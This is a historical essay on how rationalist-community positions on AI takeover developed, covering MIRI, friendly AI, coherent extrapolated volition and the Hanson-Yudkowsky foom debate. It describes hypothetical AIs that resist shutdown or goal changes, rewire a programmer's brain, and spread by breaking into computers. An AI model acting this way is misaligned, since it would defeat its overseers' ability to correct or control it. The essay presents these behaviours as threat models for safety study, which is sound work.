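# How rationalist-community positions on AI takeover changed from the 2000s to the 2020s

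## The forums, the institute and the questions they argued over

The rationalist community is a loose network of people who met mostly through a few internet forums about how to reason well. It took shape in the 2000s around the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, and it is most active offline in the San Francisco Bay Area. Throughout its history, the community has discussed AI takeover, an outcome in which AI systems gain lasting control over the future against human wishes, whether or not humans die out.

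In 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, whose first aim was to bring about smarter-than-human AI sooner. The institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, and in January 2024 it announced that it was seeking an international agreement to halt progress towards such AI. Most of the argument about AI takeover in the intervening years happened in public, on four forums.

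### From SL4 to the Alignment Forum

In the late 1990s, people interested in nanotechnology, cryonics and machine intelligence gathered on a mailing list called Extropians. Yudkowsky complained there that most people could not think coherently about technology too many "shock levels" beyond what they already knew. He explained in a mailing-list reply that a person's level depended on what had stopped shocking them, rather than what they had heard of. Someone at level 2 could calmly discuss exploring the galaxy. He then split off a new list for the most shocking material and named it SL4, for Shock Level Four. Its main topic was superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task.

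The first SL4 email went out on February 6, 2000, according to Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community*. (LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong* dates the list to around 2001, which looks like a slip of memory.) The list was small and fairly strict. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) told subscribers that it was a "topic focus" list, not a "free speech" one, and that advanced topics were preferred to going over the basics again. SL4 also had a chat room, which was less formal than the list. According to SL4's page for the room, its users overlapped considerably with those of the Extropy Institute's room, though the two were not affiliated.

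In *My recollection of how this all got started*, a long-time member says the main dispute among subscribers in those years was whether artificial general intelligence would be safe or dangerous by default. Yudkowsky said it would be dangerous. The member eventually agreed, but some others never did. The account was written some twenty years later and probably compresses events, since founding an institute to hasten AI would be odd for someone who already thought AI dangerous by default.

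In November 2006 the economist Robin Hanson started Overcoming Bias, a group blog on human rationality. He and Yudkowsky were its principal contributors. An early list of contributors also included Carl Shulman, Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and several academic economists and philosophers. Yudkowsky wrote most of what readers now call the Sequences for the blog. They are a long series of essays on probability, cognitive bias and, in places, AI.

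In February 2009 Yudkowsky used those essays as the seed material for LessWrong, a community site where readers could write posts and vote on each other's. Hanson kept Overcoming Bias as a personal blog. The original LessWrong About page credited the Future of Humanity Institute with providing the site, and included a disclaimer that neither that institute nor Oxford necessarily endorsed any view on it. Formally, the site belonged to nobody in the Singularity Institute, but Wei Dai, a regular contributor, wrote in *everything-list and the Singularity* that Yudkowsky effectively "owned" it.

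Julia Galef, Anna Salamon, Michael Smith and Andrew Critch founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) in 2012 as a spin-off of the Singularity Institute, to teach reasoning techniques in person. It had held about 60 workshops by early 2020. In 2016 it announced that it would concentrate on people working to reduce the risk from AI.

Around 2013, many of the core members stopped posting on LessWrong. MIRI had enough supporters by then for Yudkowsky to return to research, CFAR did most of its work offline, and the best-known writers left for their own blogs. Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex, which launched in February 2013, drew much of the attention that LessWrong lost. Activity on LessWrong was lowest in 2016 and 2017. A full-time team then rebuilt the site, opened a public beta in September 2017 and retired the old version in March 2018.

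The AI Alignment Forum opened in 2018 as a companion to the rebuilt LessWrong. It is a curated venue for technical work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Contributors have included MIRI's researchers and Paul Christiano, who was then at the AI company OpenAI and disagreed with MIRI on many points. The team behind LessWrong became Lightcone Infrastructure in 2021, according to the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. Lightcone, a Berkeley nonprofit, now operates both LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. MIRI, CFAR and Lightcone are separate organisations with a shared history and overlapping social circles, all based in Berkeley.

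### Why a forum about clear thinking worried about AI

LessWrong's original About page describes the site as "devoted to refining the art of human rationality", and its statement of purpose does not mention AI. The site's connection to AI comes from what went wrong on SL4.

Yudkowsky could not get the argument across. According to LessWrong's history, he was often disappointed by people who failed to reason in ways he considered obvious. He tried and failed to teach them Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. (The member who wrote the recollection of SL4 remembers that his own inability to do a basic calculation prompted Yudkowsky to write a guide to the theorem.) Yudkowsky then largely left the list to work on AI safety directly, made less progress than he wanted, and decided to teach the reasoning skills that future researchers would need.

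In *Rationality*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, he calls spreading rationality LessWrong's "not-so-hidden agenda" and explains that many causes need supporters who reason a little better than usual. His institute was an extreme case of this need. He writes that after years of getting bogged down, he "explicitly recursed on the job of creating rationalists".

Yudkowsky thought better reasoners would care more about AI, because the case for working on it loses to ordinary charity appeals unless the audience knows about certain errors. These include scope insensitivity, the tendency to feel about as much concern for a thousand victims as for a million, and the affect heuristic, which is judging something by the feeling it evokes. A donor who makes both mistakes will prefer sick kittens to an abstract danger that might affect everyone who will ever live, while one who asks what another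 dollar would achieve for each cause might not.

In his essay, Yudkowsky asks people who teach rationality to stop talking about their own cause while they teach, even if they think it the best cause there is, and to accept that many of their students will work on something else. LessWrong took a similar approach at first, with an early ban on discussing the Singularity Institute and friendly AI, Yudkowsky's name for a superintelligence designed to have, and to keep, goals good for humans. Rice's timeline lists the ban among the events it has yet to cover.

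The plan succeeded in recruiting people. By 2011 Yudkowsky thought the institute had been growing faster since he started teaching the basics. His novel-length fan fiction *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, serialised from 2010 to 2015, also brought people in. Its hero reasons the way the Sequences recommend. A quarter of the LessWrong readers who answered a 2013 survey had found the site through the story, and four of MIRI's larger 2013 donors named it when asked how they first came across the institute.

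None of this shows that clear thinking leads to worry about AI. People who learned to reason from Yudkowsky's essays and then agreed with him about AI may have followed good arguments or may have trusted a writer they admired, and the forum's growth would look the same in either case. Hanson is hard to reconcile with the hope that clear thinking would lead people to this worry, because he shared Yudkowsky's interest in bias, ran the blog where the Sequences appeared, and still rejected his picture of how advanced AI would arrive.

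### The argument for takeover

Most of what the forums have said about takeover builds on, or attacks, an argument with four steps:

1. Superintelligence is possible.
2. Its goals need not be anything like ours.
3. Most goals give it a reason to gain power.
4. In a conflict with humanity, it would win.

The first step rests on physics and biology. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second and pass signals along at about 150 metres a second, far below the physical limits. Yudkowsky has argued that a mind a million times faster than a human one ought to be physically possible, and such a mind would do a year's thinking every 31 seconds. He thought the design of the mind probably mattered more than its speed. Evolution arrived at human intelligence through small changes to an ape's brain, and it would be surprising if the first mind able to build a civilisation were also the best possible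 one. The mathematician I. J. Good had suggested in 1965 that machines able to improve themselves might quickly become much smarter than people. These arguments support the possibility of smarter-than-human machines, but they don't establish when such machines will arrive or whether any particular research programme will build them.

Step two relies on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. The standard example is a superintelligence that wants as many paperclips as possible. It might understand chemistry, markets and human psychology better than anyone alive, and use all of that understanding to make paperclips. It could know that people find its goal absurd, and use that knowledge to predict what they will do, without having any reason to want something else.

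Yudkowsky illustrates the orthogonality thesis with a huge space of possible minds in which all human minds fit inside one tiny dot. People who ask what "AIs" will want are assuming that AIs share a common character, which nothing guarantees. One objection is that a sufficiently rational agent would discover moral truths and be moved by them. The thesis denies only that the agent would have to be moved. It is weaker than readers on both sides sometimes assume, because it is about which minds could exist, not which minds a given method of building AI will tend to produce.

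Step three is instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals give an agent the same subgoals. Bostrom named both this idea and the orthogonality thesis. Suppose one system's goal is to prove theorems and another's is to cure malaria. Both do better with more computers and money, and neither can make progress once someone switches it off. So each has a reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, even if no one gave it either aim and it doesn't dislike anybody. For the same reason, an agent benefits from keeping its current goal. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Gandhi, who refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people because he doesn't currently want people to die. By analogy, an AI that can foresee a change to its goals has a reason to prevent it, which would make it harder for programmers to correct their mistakes later.

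This step applies most strongly to an agent that plans far ahead to pursue an open-ended goal. A program that answers one question and then stops has much less use for money or survival.

Some people object to the fourth step by saying that cleverness is no match for a gun. Yudkowsky answers that intelligence produced guns, as it produced spaceships and nuclear weapons, and that social skill also comes from the brain. A superintelligence would be better at the thing that gave humans their advantage over other animals. I find that most people's doubts about this step are really about circumstances.

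A single system that surpasses everyone else within a week poses a very different threat from hundreds of rival systems that improve over a decade while people watch and test them.

Together, the steps support the conclusion that takeover could happen. Arguing that it will happen unless someone prevents it requires further claims about likelihood, and most of the disagreement in the forums has been about those claims.

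### Six questions

People who accept all four steps can still disagree about almost everything practical. Their disagreements come down to six questions.

1. How fast? Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. At one extreme is "foom", the forum word for a takeoff of days or weeks by a single system, usually through recursive self-improvement: the AI improves its own design, which makes it better at the next improvement. At the other extreme takeoff lasts years or decades and involves many systems.
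2. How soon? Forecasts are older than the forums. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote in 1993 that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years.
3. What goals would AI have by default, if its makers took no special care? The orthogonality thesis leaves room for nearly anything, so the answer has to come from how people actually build the systems.
4. How hard is alignment? It may be ordinary engineering, where people learn from failures and fix them. It may also be a problem where the first serious failure leaves nobody in a position to try again.
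5. Who should build it? Candidates have included one small and careful team, competing companies, governments, and nobody at all.
6. What should people do now? They can do research, recruit researchers, try to influence AI companies, or go into politics.

The answers to these questions partly depend on one another. If takeoff takes a week, whoever builds the first system decides the outcome for everyone and there is little chance to correct mistakes, so it matters a great deal who that builder is. If takeoff takes ten years, governments and rival developers have time to react, and people can learn from early failures. But someone can stop believing in foom and remain just as pessimistic, for instance because they think alignment is too hard to solve even in ten years.

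### Whose views count as the community's

Yudkowsky and MIRI have written so much about takeover that outsiders often mistake their position for the community's. Members have disagreed with them from the start, as the SL4 arguments show. Surveys are better evidence of what members believe than popular LessWrong posts, whose scores show only that most voters liked them.

It is also hard to say who the members are. The EA Forum's *Rationality community* defines the community by its interests, which include Bayesian reasoning, cognitive bias and existential risk, and by its centre, LessWrong, with Yudkowsky and Alexander as the main influences. Many people fit part of that description. Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good and then do it, overlap heavily with rationalists, yet some people in each group disown the other. Others call themselves "rationalist-adjacent"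 or "post-rationalist". The member who remembers SL4 calls himself a post-rationalist, although he has been around the community since before LessWrong existed. Two critics, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, treat rationalism as part of a larger group of ideologies that includes transhumanism and effective altruism.

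## 2000 to 2009: from hastening superintelligence to making it friendly

Brian Atkins, Sabine Stoeckel (later Sabine Atkins) and Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) on July 27, 2000, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. "The Singularity" was the futurists' name for the arrival of smarter-than-human minds and the upheaval they expected to follow, and the founders wanted it soon. In a January 2024 account of its history, MIRI attributed this hurry to an assumption that greater-than-human intelligence would bring greater-than-human morality. On that assumption, there was no safety reason to go slowly, because such a mind would work out for itself what it ought to do and its makers would not need to choose its goals.

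Before the Singularity Institute existed, Yudkowsky proposed in *The Plan to Singularity* to start a whole AI industry and develop the software in the open. Once he had an institute, he added a note calling much of the plan obsolete, because a private research team would now design the AI. In *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, he told prospective donors that the institute's long-term purpose was to "directly implement" the Singularity.

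### Seed AI

The team meant to build a seed AI, a small, hand-designed program that was supposed to reach superintelligence through recursive self-improvement. How fast that would happen became a major dispute in the forums from 2008. The plan would have appealed to a small charity because its staff would have to write only the seed, meaning the parts that let the program understand and modify its own code.

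In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a nearly book-length document, Yudkowsky (2001) explained how to give such a program good goals. He told designers to plan for the worst. A toll bridge's accountant should assume half the expected traffic, while its engineer should assume ten times as much, mostly fifteen-ton trucks. Similarly, designers of a friendly AI should assume that it will reach superintelligence in weeks or hours, that it will have its own advanced nanotechnology, and that they will get no second attempt. Yudkowsky thought an extremely fast takeoff was also the most likely outcome.

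If Yudkowsky was right, the first AI of this kind would have nearly absolute physical power over the world, whatever its makers intended. He did not treat this as a reason to stop. He argued that humans evolved a tendency to abuse power, and that an AI without that history might never use enormous power in a way people would find obnoxious. It might become what he called a Sysop, an operating system for all the matter in human space. People could live as they liked, but killing or harming someone without their consent would be as impossible as breaking a law of physics.

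So an AI would have ended up in control of nearly everything even if the plan had succeeded. Success differed from takeover in whether people would have wanted the result, which depended entirely on the AI's goals. Yudkowsky had little interest in preventing the technology at this stage. In the headings of his policy chapter, he marked regulation and relinquishment (deciding to give the technology up) with a minus sign.

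### A goal system that expects to be wrong

*Creating Friendly AI* splits the design problem into content, acquisition and structure. Content is about getting the AI to make a particular decision correctly, acquisition about whether it can learn what the correct decisions are, and structure about whether it wants to learn them. Yudkowsky thought acquisition was probably harder than structure, but he concentrated on structure because anyone who could build an AI clever enough to be dangerous would already have solved the general problem of learning.

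An AI that is certain of its goals will defend them. Suppose it has goals G1, G2 and G3, and a programmer wants to delete G3. The AI's later self will pursue all three goals if the AI blocks the change, but only two if it allows it. Blocking the change will therefore satisfy more of the goals it has now, so it does, for much the same reason that Gandhi refuses the pill.

Lesser goals don't cause this trouble, because an AI that does one thing only as a means to another will drop it on learning that it doesn't work. Yudkowsky proposed making the highest goals equally open to evidence. Under what he called external reference semantics, the AI pursues whatever "friendliness" really refers to and treats its current description of friendliness as a hypothesis. A programmer's statement then counts as evidence about that hypothesis, as a thermometer reading is evidence about the temperature.

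In his worked example, an AI thinks some action X is 90 percent likely to be friendly, so X is friendly in 90,000 of 100,000 possible worlds. The programmers call X friendly in 72,000 of those worlds, and mistakenly do so in 100 of the 10,000 worlds where it is unfriendly. After hearing "X is friendly", the AI should therefore put the probability that X is friendly at 72,000 / 72,100, or 99.86 percent. If a programmer instead says X is unfriendly, the AI should become 99.9 percent sure of that, even though it started out 90 percent sure that X was friendly.

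This also gives the AI a reason to accept correction. If a plan has a 90 percent chance of fitting the current description of friendliness, and that description has a 90 percent chance of being right, the plan has only an 81 percent chance of being friendly. The AI can do better by learning more about friendliness, so by its own standards it would be a mistake for the AI to silence the people who know about it.

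Yudkowsky showed why a cruder fix would fail. He imagined a programmer telling an AI to love its mommy and daddy, which leads the AI to start turning the universe into copies of the programmer. The programmer protests and gives the AI a higher goal, which the AI interprets as maximising the programmer's satisfaction with the AI's goals. The AI then plans to rewire the programmer's brain to produce that satisfaction. It understands that the programmer objects, but predicts that the objection will disappear after the rewiring.

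Yudkowsky discussed several problems with external reference semantics. If a number labeled a probability is really just a weight that goes up or down when certain signals arrive, the AI may pursue the signals. The AI's trust in the programmers is also circular, since they are the ones who told it they are reliable. An AI that caught them in a serious lie might have to throw out nearly everything they had taught it.

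He hoped the AI would examine where its goals had come from and repair whatever had gone wrong along the way. It would correct a goal distorted by a programmer's slip, much as a typist who means to write "friendly" and sees "frqendly" fixes the typo. He even hoped that rival teams could end up with the same AI, provided each gave it enough correct material to start from. This was a design on paper for a kind of program that nobody had built. The probability calculation is sound, but it assumes an AI whose concept of friendliness already refers to the right thing.

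### What changed around 2003

According to MIRI, Yudkowsky looked into the friendly AI problem and concluded that he had been completely wrong to think that greater intelligence implies greater morality, and the institute shifted its focus to the problem around 2003. His beliefs seem to have changed earlier. By June 2001 he had already written hundreds of pages on how to design friendly goals, which would have been unnecessary if intelligence produced such goals by itself.

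In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) says that at sixteen he made a "huge philosophical blunder" about how morality worked, which led him to think he only had to build a powerful self-improving process and let it run. He didn't admit there was a problem until he was twenty, the age he reached in September 1999. So he probably had doubts by the time he helped found the institute, and they took a few years to change its purpose.

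By 2004 Yudkowsky described human extinction as an easier engineering project than friendly AI. He thought someone could cause it by trying AI designs until one worked, without understanding why it worked. Cheaper computing power made this easier every year but did not make it easier to build a friendly AI. He still intended to build the first superintelligence, but he now wanted to move quickly because a careless team might build one first.

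### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2001, Yudkowsky's rough working definition of friendly behaviour was to avoid doing things to people against their will and to try to fulfil their requests. In his 2004 essay, he tried to specify what a friendly superintelligence should aim at. He proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the idea that it should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better.

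Yudkowsky starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and is choosing between two closed boxes. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him what he asked for wouldn't help him. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, because Fred would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was.

To extrapolate people's volition, the AI would model each person's mind and predict what they would want if they knew more and thought faster. A week's extra thought, for example, might reveal a much simpler way to get something. The AI would also account for the kind of people they wish they were. Fred might want to murder Steve out of hatred, but believe that hatred never justifies killing and hope to outgrow his own. Yudkowsky would leave the murder out of Fred's volition. Finally, the AI would model people maturing together, because nobody forms their opinions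 in isolation.

Yudkowsky named three ways the predictions could go wrong. A person's future wishes might depend on chance, which he called spread. They might contradict each other, which he called muddle, as when someone would complain about getting a banana and also about not getting one. Or the result might be so far from what the person thinks today that nobody could explain it to them, which he called distance.

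"Coherent" means that many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree, with little spread or muddle, and no strong disagreement cancels them out. A weak and muddled preference held by 60 percent of humanity could therefore lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 percent. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to require far less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. In his example, there is an 80 percent chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons no one today could understand. The AI shouldn't then fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but it should probably stop people from destroying the cheesecakes they have.

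If people's wishes diverged, the AI would leave the choice for them to make later. If the whole calculation was too chaotic, it would call a programmer or shut down, so that it failed visibly and safely.

He revised part of this within two days and left the revision in the published essay. He had been confusing a method for asking humanity what it wants with a description of a nice world to live in. CEV was meant to be the method, an "initial dynamic" that would work out what humanity wants and then let those wishes determine its replacement, which might not be an AI. The rules about degrees of agreement belonged mostly to the description of a nice world, and he worried that building them in from the start would make later improvements too hard. He called the essay obsolete and said he might scrap the idea in 2005, but he went on to defend the proposal for another twenty-five pages. LessWrong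 Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* therefore goes too far when it reports that he considered CEV obsolete almost as soon as he published it.

In 2001, *Creating Friendly AI* described friendliness as something outside the AI, which the AI would learn about from its programmers. But in June 2004 Yudkowsky told the SL4 list that if the collective volition design worked, humanity's volition would itself be the function that made decisions about the AI's code, rather than something external for a separate AI to satisfy.

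### Why he rejected a list of rules

Yudkowsky complained that everyone else who wrote about AI morality had a short list of great principles, like Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. He thought such lists work on people only because people already share most of what the lists leave out. A student who hears "do no harm" fills in the rest from ordinary human feelings, which an AI built from scratch does not have.

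To put the point mathematically, he expressed what humans care about as a sum of parts, U₁ + U₂ + U₃ and so on, up to perhaps U₂₄₅, though he knew that people don't really work this way. Ten commandments might at best give the AI inaccurate copies of the first ten parts, V₁ to V₁₀, and the AI would ignore U₁₁ to U₂₄₅ completely. If liberty were among the missing parts, the AI might protect people from harm by locking them all up.

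Yudkowsky objected that people who wrote lists of moral principles for an AI had no plan for discovering that their principles were wrong. Even an accurate list would fix the morals of one period forever. People once considered slavery normal, and later generations may find something in our own lives just as horrifying.

A list also gives the programmers far more say than anyone else. To show why this should bother them, Yudkowsky asked what advice an American would give al-Qaeda programmers who were writing a superintelligence and sincerely wanted to avoid a mistake. Telling them to write down their deepest principles would be terrible advice. It would be better to tell them to distrust their present selves, work out what they would think if they were wiser, and include everyone else in the calculation, and Yudkowsky concluded that he should do the same. Tarleton (2010), in *Coherent Extrapolated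 Volition*, later restated the case in academic terms, arguing that programming in any particular moral theory runs into philosophical and ethical difficulties, so a system should instead discover what people would want on reflection.

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) reduces the programmers' influence but doesn't remove it. They still have to decide what counts as reflection, including how far to extrapolate people's wishes and which changes to consider first. Yudkowsky accepted that different starting definitions might lead to different final answers.

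### What he thought unsolved

The essay describes what the AI should aim at but says almost nothing about how to build it. Yudkowsky wrote that doing it with ordinary programming would be "a thousand lightyears beyond hopeless". The plan was instead to teach an AI that was already generally intelligent, which left all the technical problems unsolved. He also said the problems he was still working on might turn out to be impossible or badly defined.

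He didn't know whether human wishes would cohere. He was hopeful because enemies want opposite things, so their hatreds tend to cancel out, while the wishes of people who love everyone add up. Many quarrels also rest on factual mistakes that better knowledge would remove. He admitted that humanity might still not want anything in the required sense, and he ruled out forcing the AI to produce an answer in that case.

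Yudkowsky also did not know whether the answer would be humane. If only 20 percent of people cared about fairness, even after extrapolation, the other 80 percent might allow anyone with a computer to create conscious beings and torture them, since the rule would not harm that majority. He called such a selfish majority "a real possibility".

Christian Rovner, who questioned Yudkowsky about the proposal, found this disturbing and asked why it allowed a majority to coerce anyone. Yudkowsky replied that an AI could learn about inalienable rights only from the people who believe in them, and that a programmer who wrote in a bill of rights would be taking over the world. He expected that if he listed ten rights himself, he would get at least three wrong. His reply is consistent, but it gives a reason to accept the danger Rovner pointed out, not a way to remove it.

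Programmers could not steer a running CEV. Their remaining safeguard was to shut it down, and they might appoint a "Last Judge" to look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no. Yudkowsky recognized that the judge might reject moral progress, since someone from 1800 shown the America of 2000 would recoil from interracial marriage. A Last Judge is more useful for stopping obviously terrible outcomes than for deciding cases where people would disagree about whether the outcome is good.

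He was also unsure whether a sufficiently detailed prediction of a person would itself be a person, and asked the questioner to ask again in a year. He did not want people to speculate about what CEV would choose, and announced that SL4 members could argue about that only after donating to the institute. A donation of 10 dollars allowed 48 hours of argument, and 1,000 dollars allowed it until the Singularity. Anyone could still point out problems with the proposal for free.

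### The burning building and the missing value

Yudkowsky made the case against short lists again on Overcoming Bias, for a larger audience. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), he imagines the Outcome Pump, a time machine that keeps resetting time until an outcome its user has specified occurs. It has no mind, so it cannot misunderstand anyone or bear a grudge.

Your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, and you can't reach her. You show the device a photograph of her and tell it to favour futures in which she is farther from the centre of the building. You expect a firefighter to carry her out. Instead, the gas main explodes and throws her body into the air, away from the centre of the building, which satisfies your instruction.

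It also has a regret button, and it strongly avoids futures in which anyone presses the button. A burning beam falls and crushes you as you reach for the button, and that future scores well because you never press it.

A more careful wish can still go wrong. If you ask for your mother to be alive, she might survive in a coma. If you ask for her to be healthy, a rescuer might die saving her, and you would have to specify how much the rescuer's death matters compared with her life. Each condition rules out some bad futures but leaves others. A human neighbour who heard you shout for help would never think of blowing up the building, because the neighbour already cares about most of the things you didn't mention. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it contains the whole of human morality, and that a machine that already shared your values would hardly need the wish.

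*Value is Fragile* (2009) argues that leaving just one human value out of a mind can ruin nearly everything people would have valued about the future. Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has almost all human values but lacks boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over. It might find the best experience and repeat it until the end of time. Another mind might value all the right feelings but not their connection to anything real, and so enjoy the sense of making a great discovery without discovering anything.

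Yudkowsky didn't claim that every omission would be this bad, only that more than one could be. Some readers were happy to imagine a future full of strange beings with their own interests, and saw no need for it to suit human taste. He answered that these imagined beings already have a good deal in common with us, because they are conscious, get bored, and care about one another. A future that nobody steered towards these traits, such as a galaxy turned into paperclips, would probably lack them.

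The argument depends on a powerful optimiser as well as an incomplete goal. A thermostat's goal leaves out almost everything people value, but the thermostat does no damage because it can do very little. The Outcome Pump is dangerous because it can search every possible future for the one that best fits a bad description.

### Complex, unknown or unwanted

Later readers often treated these essays as making one claim about AI and human values. There are three, and they need different evidence:

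- Human values are complex, so no short description captures them.
- An AI would not know what human values are.
- An AI would not care about human values, even if it knew them.

The claim that human values are complex is about people and does not depend on anyone building an AI. The evidence for it comes from psychology and from the repeated failure of short moral formulas. It matters for AI because somebody has to put those values into the machine's goals. If the values fitted into ten lines of code, a programmer could write them in and check them.

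Yudkowsky saw ignorance of human values as a problem for young AIs that more learning would solve, not one that would persist in a superintelligence. In 2001 he expected a more intelligent AI to be better at learning about friendliness, and suggested that it could scan its programmers' brains to find out why they held a belief. His proposal of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) depends on an AI that predicts people's wishes better than they can themselves.

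Yudkowsky was much more worried about whether an AI would care about people's objections than about whether it would understand them. The AI that plans to rewire its programmer's brain knows exactly why the programmer objects, but goes ahead because the objection has no place in its goals. Yudkowsky's 2001 work on structure was an attempt to solve this problem, which knowledge alone would not have solved.

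The burning building example makes it easy to confuse a machine that doesn't understand what you want with one that doesn't aim for it, because the Outcome Pump neither knows nor cares about anything. Greater intelligence alone would not prevent the explosion. If a superintelligence understood perfectly why you want your mother back but still aimed only at her distance from the building, the gas main would explode just the same. Language models that can explain what is wrong with the explosion are evidence about whether a machine can understand what people want, but people were still arguing in the 2020s about whether they are evidence about anything more.

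## 2008 to 2013: the debate over a sudden intelligence explosion

An AI with a badly chosen goal is most dangerous if it becomes powerful before anyone can correct it. Yudkowsky had been telling designers since 2001 to prepare for a takeoff of weeks or hours. Robin Hanson, who shared the blog Overcoming Bias with him, didn't find this plausible. They argued about it there in June 2008, at length that November and December, and again in person in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collected the exchange, along with guest posts by Carl Shulman and the economist James Miller.

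Both men expected major change. Hanson had predicted that machine intelligence would make the world economy double every one to twelve months. Yudkowsky remarked that most people who rejected foom objected to its speed, whereas Hanson objected to the claim that it would be local, meaning that a single AI or project would outgrow everyone else.

### Yudkowsky's case

Yudkowsky described a foom as ending with an AI far more capable than anything else. It could soon produce technology that would take humans decades to develop, probably including molecular nanotechnology. He had several reasons to expect this and considered recursion the most important.

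Evolution produced the human brain, and people then invented farming, writing and science. These gave people more food, more colleagues and better methods, but nobody could use them to redesign the brain. An AI, however, could redesign itself. If a programmer asked it to write a better algorithm for storing its own memories, it would solve this like any other programming problem, but it could then install the new algorithm in itself and start on the next problem with a better memory.

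Yudkowsky compared this to a bond that pays $10 a year. An owner who spends the interest has received $30 after three years, while one who reinvests it in more bonds gets compound growth. He thought human history was a poor guide to a self-improving AI because people had never been able to use their discoveries to improve their own brains.

Some programs could already improve themselves, and he had to explain why none of them had set off an intelligence explosion. An optimising compiler, for example, rewrites other programs so that they run faster. If it is run on its own code and becomes 20 percent faster, then even on generous assumptions a second pass brings the total gain to 24 percent and a third to 24.8 percent, and the total never exceeds 25 percent.

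EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built around 1980, came closer. It used rules of thumb and could revise them, including its rules for revising rules. It became champion at the war game Traveller without having played a human before. But its improvements led to too few further improvements, and it stalled even though Lenat helped weed out bad rules.

Yudkowsky explained the difference between stalling and foom with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The average number of further fissions that each fission causes is called k. At a k of 0.9994 the reaction dies out, but in Fermi's reactor k reached 1.0006 and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. The difference between these outcomes was a 57th layer added to the reactor and a control rod pulled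 out another foot.

Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI to either stall or explode in intelligence. Improving at a steady pace that people could follow would require exactly the right rate of diminishing returns, which he thought very unlikely. He also thought nobody could calculate the path in advance, because it would have too many jumps and bottlenecks.

He expected some of the jumps to come from insight, meaning knowledge that makes a range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did in physics. Programmers with the right few insights into intelligence could suddenly pull ahead of rivals who lacked them. The AI's own ability would jump when it understood the theory of AI as well as its makers did.

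Yudkowsky thought another jump could come from spare hardware. An AI that would need fifty years to finish its planned improvements might speed up the work by breaking into badly protected computers across the internet, or by renting them. It might spread onto 5,000 times as much hardware in five minutes, whereas our ancestors' brains took five million years to grow about fivefold. He also guessed, without real numbers, that an ordinary desktop computer could run a mind about as formidable as a human one if somebody knew how to program it.

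Yudkowsky's last major argument compared humans with chimpanzees, which by his figure share about 95 percent of our DNA. The human brain is only about three times as large as one would expect in a primate of our size, yet humans build things that no chimpanzee could. This difference in ability evidently did not require a thousand times as many genes or a hundred times as much computing power, so a few changes to a mind's design might make it vastly more capable. He called this only a light suggestion, since several million years is long enough for many changes to add up.

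### Hanson's case

Hanson preferred to start with what economists had learned about growth. As he read the record, growth had sped up dramatically three times, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. The jumps were similar in size. Farming, for instance, raised the growth rate about a hundredfold. He expected another such jump, but the whole economy had shared in the farming and industrial ones. Britain started the Industrial Revolution and dominated much of the world for a while, but other countries copied its methods and caught up.

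Hanson explained the gap between humans and chimpanzees in the same terms. When the ancestors of humans evolved better brains, chimpanzees couldn't copy them, because useful genes don't cross from one species to another. Farmers and factory owners, however, could imitate their neighbours. He therefore thought a leader's advantage depended mainly on how easily others could copy its innovations, and copying had become increasingly easy.

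Yudkowsky replied that nobody could install a stolen AI algorithm in a human brain. This is a good reason to think that humans would fall behind AIs, but it doesn't show that one AI would outpace the others. Hanson asked why one AI's innovations would not soon spread to the rest, and said he was still waiting for Yudkowsky to argue this key point.

Hanson also described an imaginary company called UberTool, which would use its tools to make better tools, keep them secret, and then suddenly take over most industries. The nearest real example he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computers. By 1968 Engelbart's team was demonstrating the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that a few more key insights would have saved it, because good tools also need thousands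 of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky found the comparison baffling because a computer mouse doesn't design better mice. He thought the outcome might have been different if each click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point. He guessed that computers had made people perhaps 10 percent better at the kind of work that leads to better computers, an estimate Hanson thought was far too low.

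They also disagreed about what intelligence consists of. After EURISKO, Lenat spent decades on Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, because he had decided that a clever design could get only so far without a great deal of content. Hanson found this quite plausible. If most of intelligence is accumulated knowledge, no single change to the design can produce a sudden leap. Yudkowsky said Cyc had no real knowledge, only English words arranged in tree structures, and that he wouldn't fear it on a computer the size of the Moon. (Both were writing well before language models that learn from huge amounts of text.)

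In 2010 Hanson made a similar argument by comparing minds to cities. New York's land is worth trillions of dollars because of how the city is organised, yet nobody worries that somebody will discover a deep theory of cities, build a perfect one and conquer the world with the profits. He thought that cities work because people have got many details right, and that minds also have so many interdependent parts that nobody would know enough to redesign one from scratch.

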